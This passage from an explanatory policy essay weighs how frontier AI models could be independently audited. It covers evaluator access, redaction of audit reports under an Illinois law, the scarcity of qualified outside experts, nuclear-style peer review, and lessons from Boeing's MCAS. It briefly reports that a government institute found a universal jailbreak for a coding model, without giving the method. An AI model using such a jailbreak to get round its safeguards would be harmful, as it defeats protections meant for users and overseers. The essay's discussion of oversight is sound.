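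The companies' public positions therefore look close to their critics', and the test will be whether the contracts they sign match those positions. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026, which the California committee quotes, would give evaluators the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. The evaluators could publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review. These terms would improve on those of METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had a general right to veto.

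In Illinois, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety, and it must normally describe and justify what it removed. The Act guarantees the state authorities only a redacted copy, so a regulator might never read the passage that explains why an auditor doubted a rating.

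Companies have good reasons to keep some findings private, since a full account of how a model helped design a pathogen would be dangerous. The columnist suggests letting an independent security expert decide what to withhold, while still publishing the auditor's conclusion and any serious disagreement. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and have the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair. Illinois could easily add that confirmation. Without it, readers may be unable to tell whether a summary is fair, as with MCAS, whose hazard table the FAA has withheld from the public.

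### Does the expertise sit inside the companies?

The main objection to outside checks is that few outsiders are qualified to make them. Hatheway, who wants more independent testing, reports that most researchers capable of evaluating the leading systems work for the companies building them. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned. Illinois has ordered an audit, but Malackowski and Malackowski complain that the profession meant to carry it out does not yet exist.

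The FAA delegated work to Boeing for much the same reason. The objection is serious because an incompetent audit could lead people to trust a wrong rating more.

David Victor, a professor of public policy, suggests in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies copy the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has experts from each company inspect the others' plants. Victor, who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer. He thinks embedded evaluators would do a similar job but lack the independence they need.

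Peer review by engineers from other companies brings in people who know what to look for without letting a company inspect itself. It would be harder to arrange in AI, where companies guard their methods and would not want to lend their best engineers to a rival. It might also miss mistakes that a whole industry shares. Other aircraft manufacturers made the same assumption as Boeing about pilots' reaction times, so an engineer from one of them might have accepted Boeing's reasoning.

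Outsiders have found things that a developer's own testers missed. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex far faster than the results of OpenAI's paid specialists had suggested was possible. The institute needed access and skilled staff, but it did not need to know how to build the model, so checking a rating can require much less knowledge than designing the product.

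An outside auditor of MCAS could have asked the same questions that Boeing's representatives asked about false sensor data and repeated activations. The auditor would have needed Boeing's data and simulator to answer them, and the authority to insist on an answer.

The shortage of experts is therefore a better reason to train auditors and give them access than to leave the ratings to developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting university researchers and certifying auditors at several levels of skill. They would also let recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical tasks, under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. The lead auditor could then use the former employee's knowledge of how the developer runs its tests to decide whether it ran the right ones.
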